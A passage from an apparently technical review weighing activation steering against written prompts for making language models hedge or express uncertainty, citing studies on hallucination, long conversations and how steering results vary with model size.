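- **The model resists the instruction.** In Bas and Novak's study, steering raised the hallucination score over 60 points higher than prompting did. That is useful for testing a model's weaknesses, though it doesn't show that steering in the opposite direction prevents hallucination.
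- **The aim is to study the model.** A prompt can't test whether a particular direction affects hedging.
- **The aim is to create training examples.** Steering can supply answers in styles that a model rarely adopts by itself, as in Zhang and colleagues' method.
- **The strength has to vary between answers.** Ji and colleagues' method sets α separately for each question. A fair comparison would use the same uncertainty estimates to choose between a mild and a strong written instruction.

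The case for steering is less convincing in long conversations. Subbiah and colleagues mention that models can lose track of instructions as a conversation grows, which would favour a steering vector because it is applied at every token. But in an earlier experiment, contrastive activation addition also deteriorated badly over 20 turns because the replies became repetitive.

The evidence on reliability comes almost entirely from small open models. In the experiments on reliability, prediction, transfer and combination described here, the largest model is Tan and colleagues' Qwen, with 14 billion parameters. Fan and colleagues' largest has 3 billion. There are some signs that steering gets easier with size. In the Pythia family, Billa could steer 5 of 23 concepts in the smallest model (160 million parameters) and 9 of 23 in the largest (6.9 billion), though the number did not rise between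 2.8 and 6.9 billion. Billa also cites research at Anthropic that found linear directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that they affect its behaviour. Those results show that steering can work in a much larger model, but they don't measure how often a doubt vector would push such a model the wrong way.
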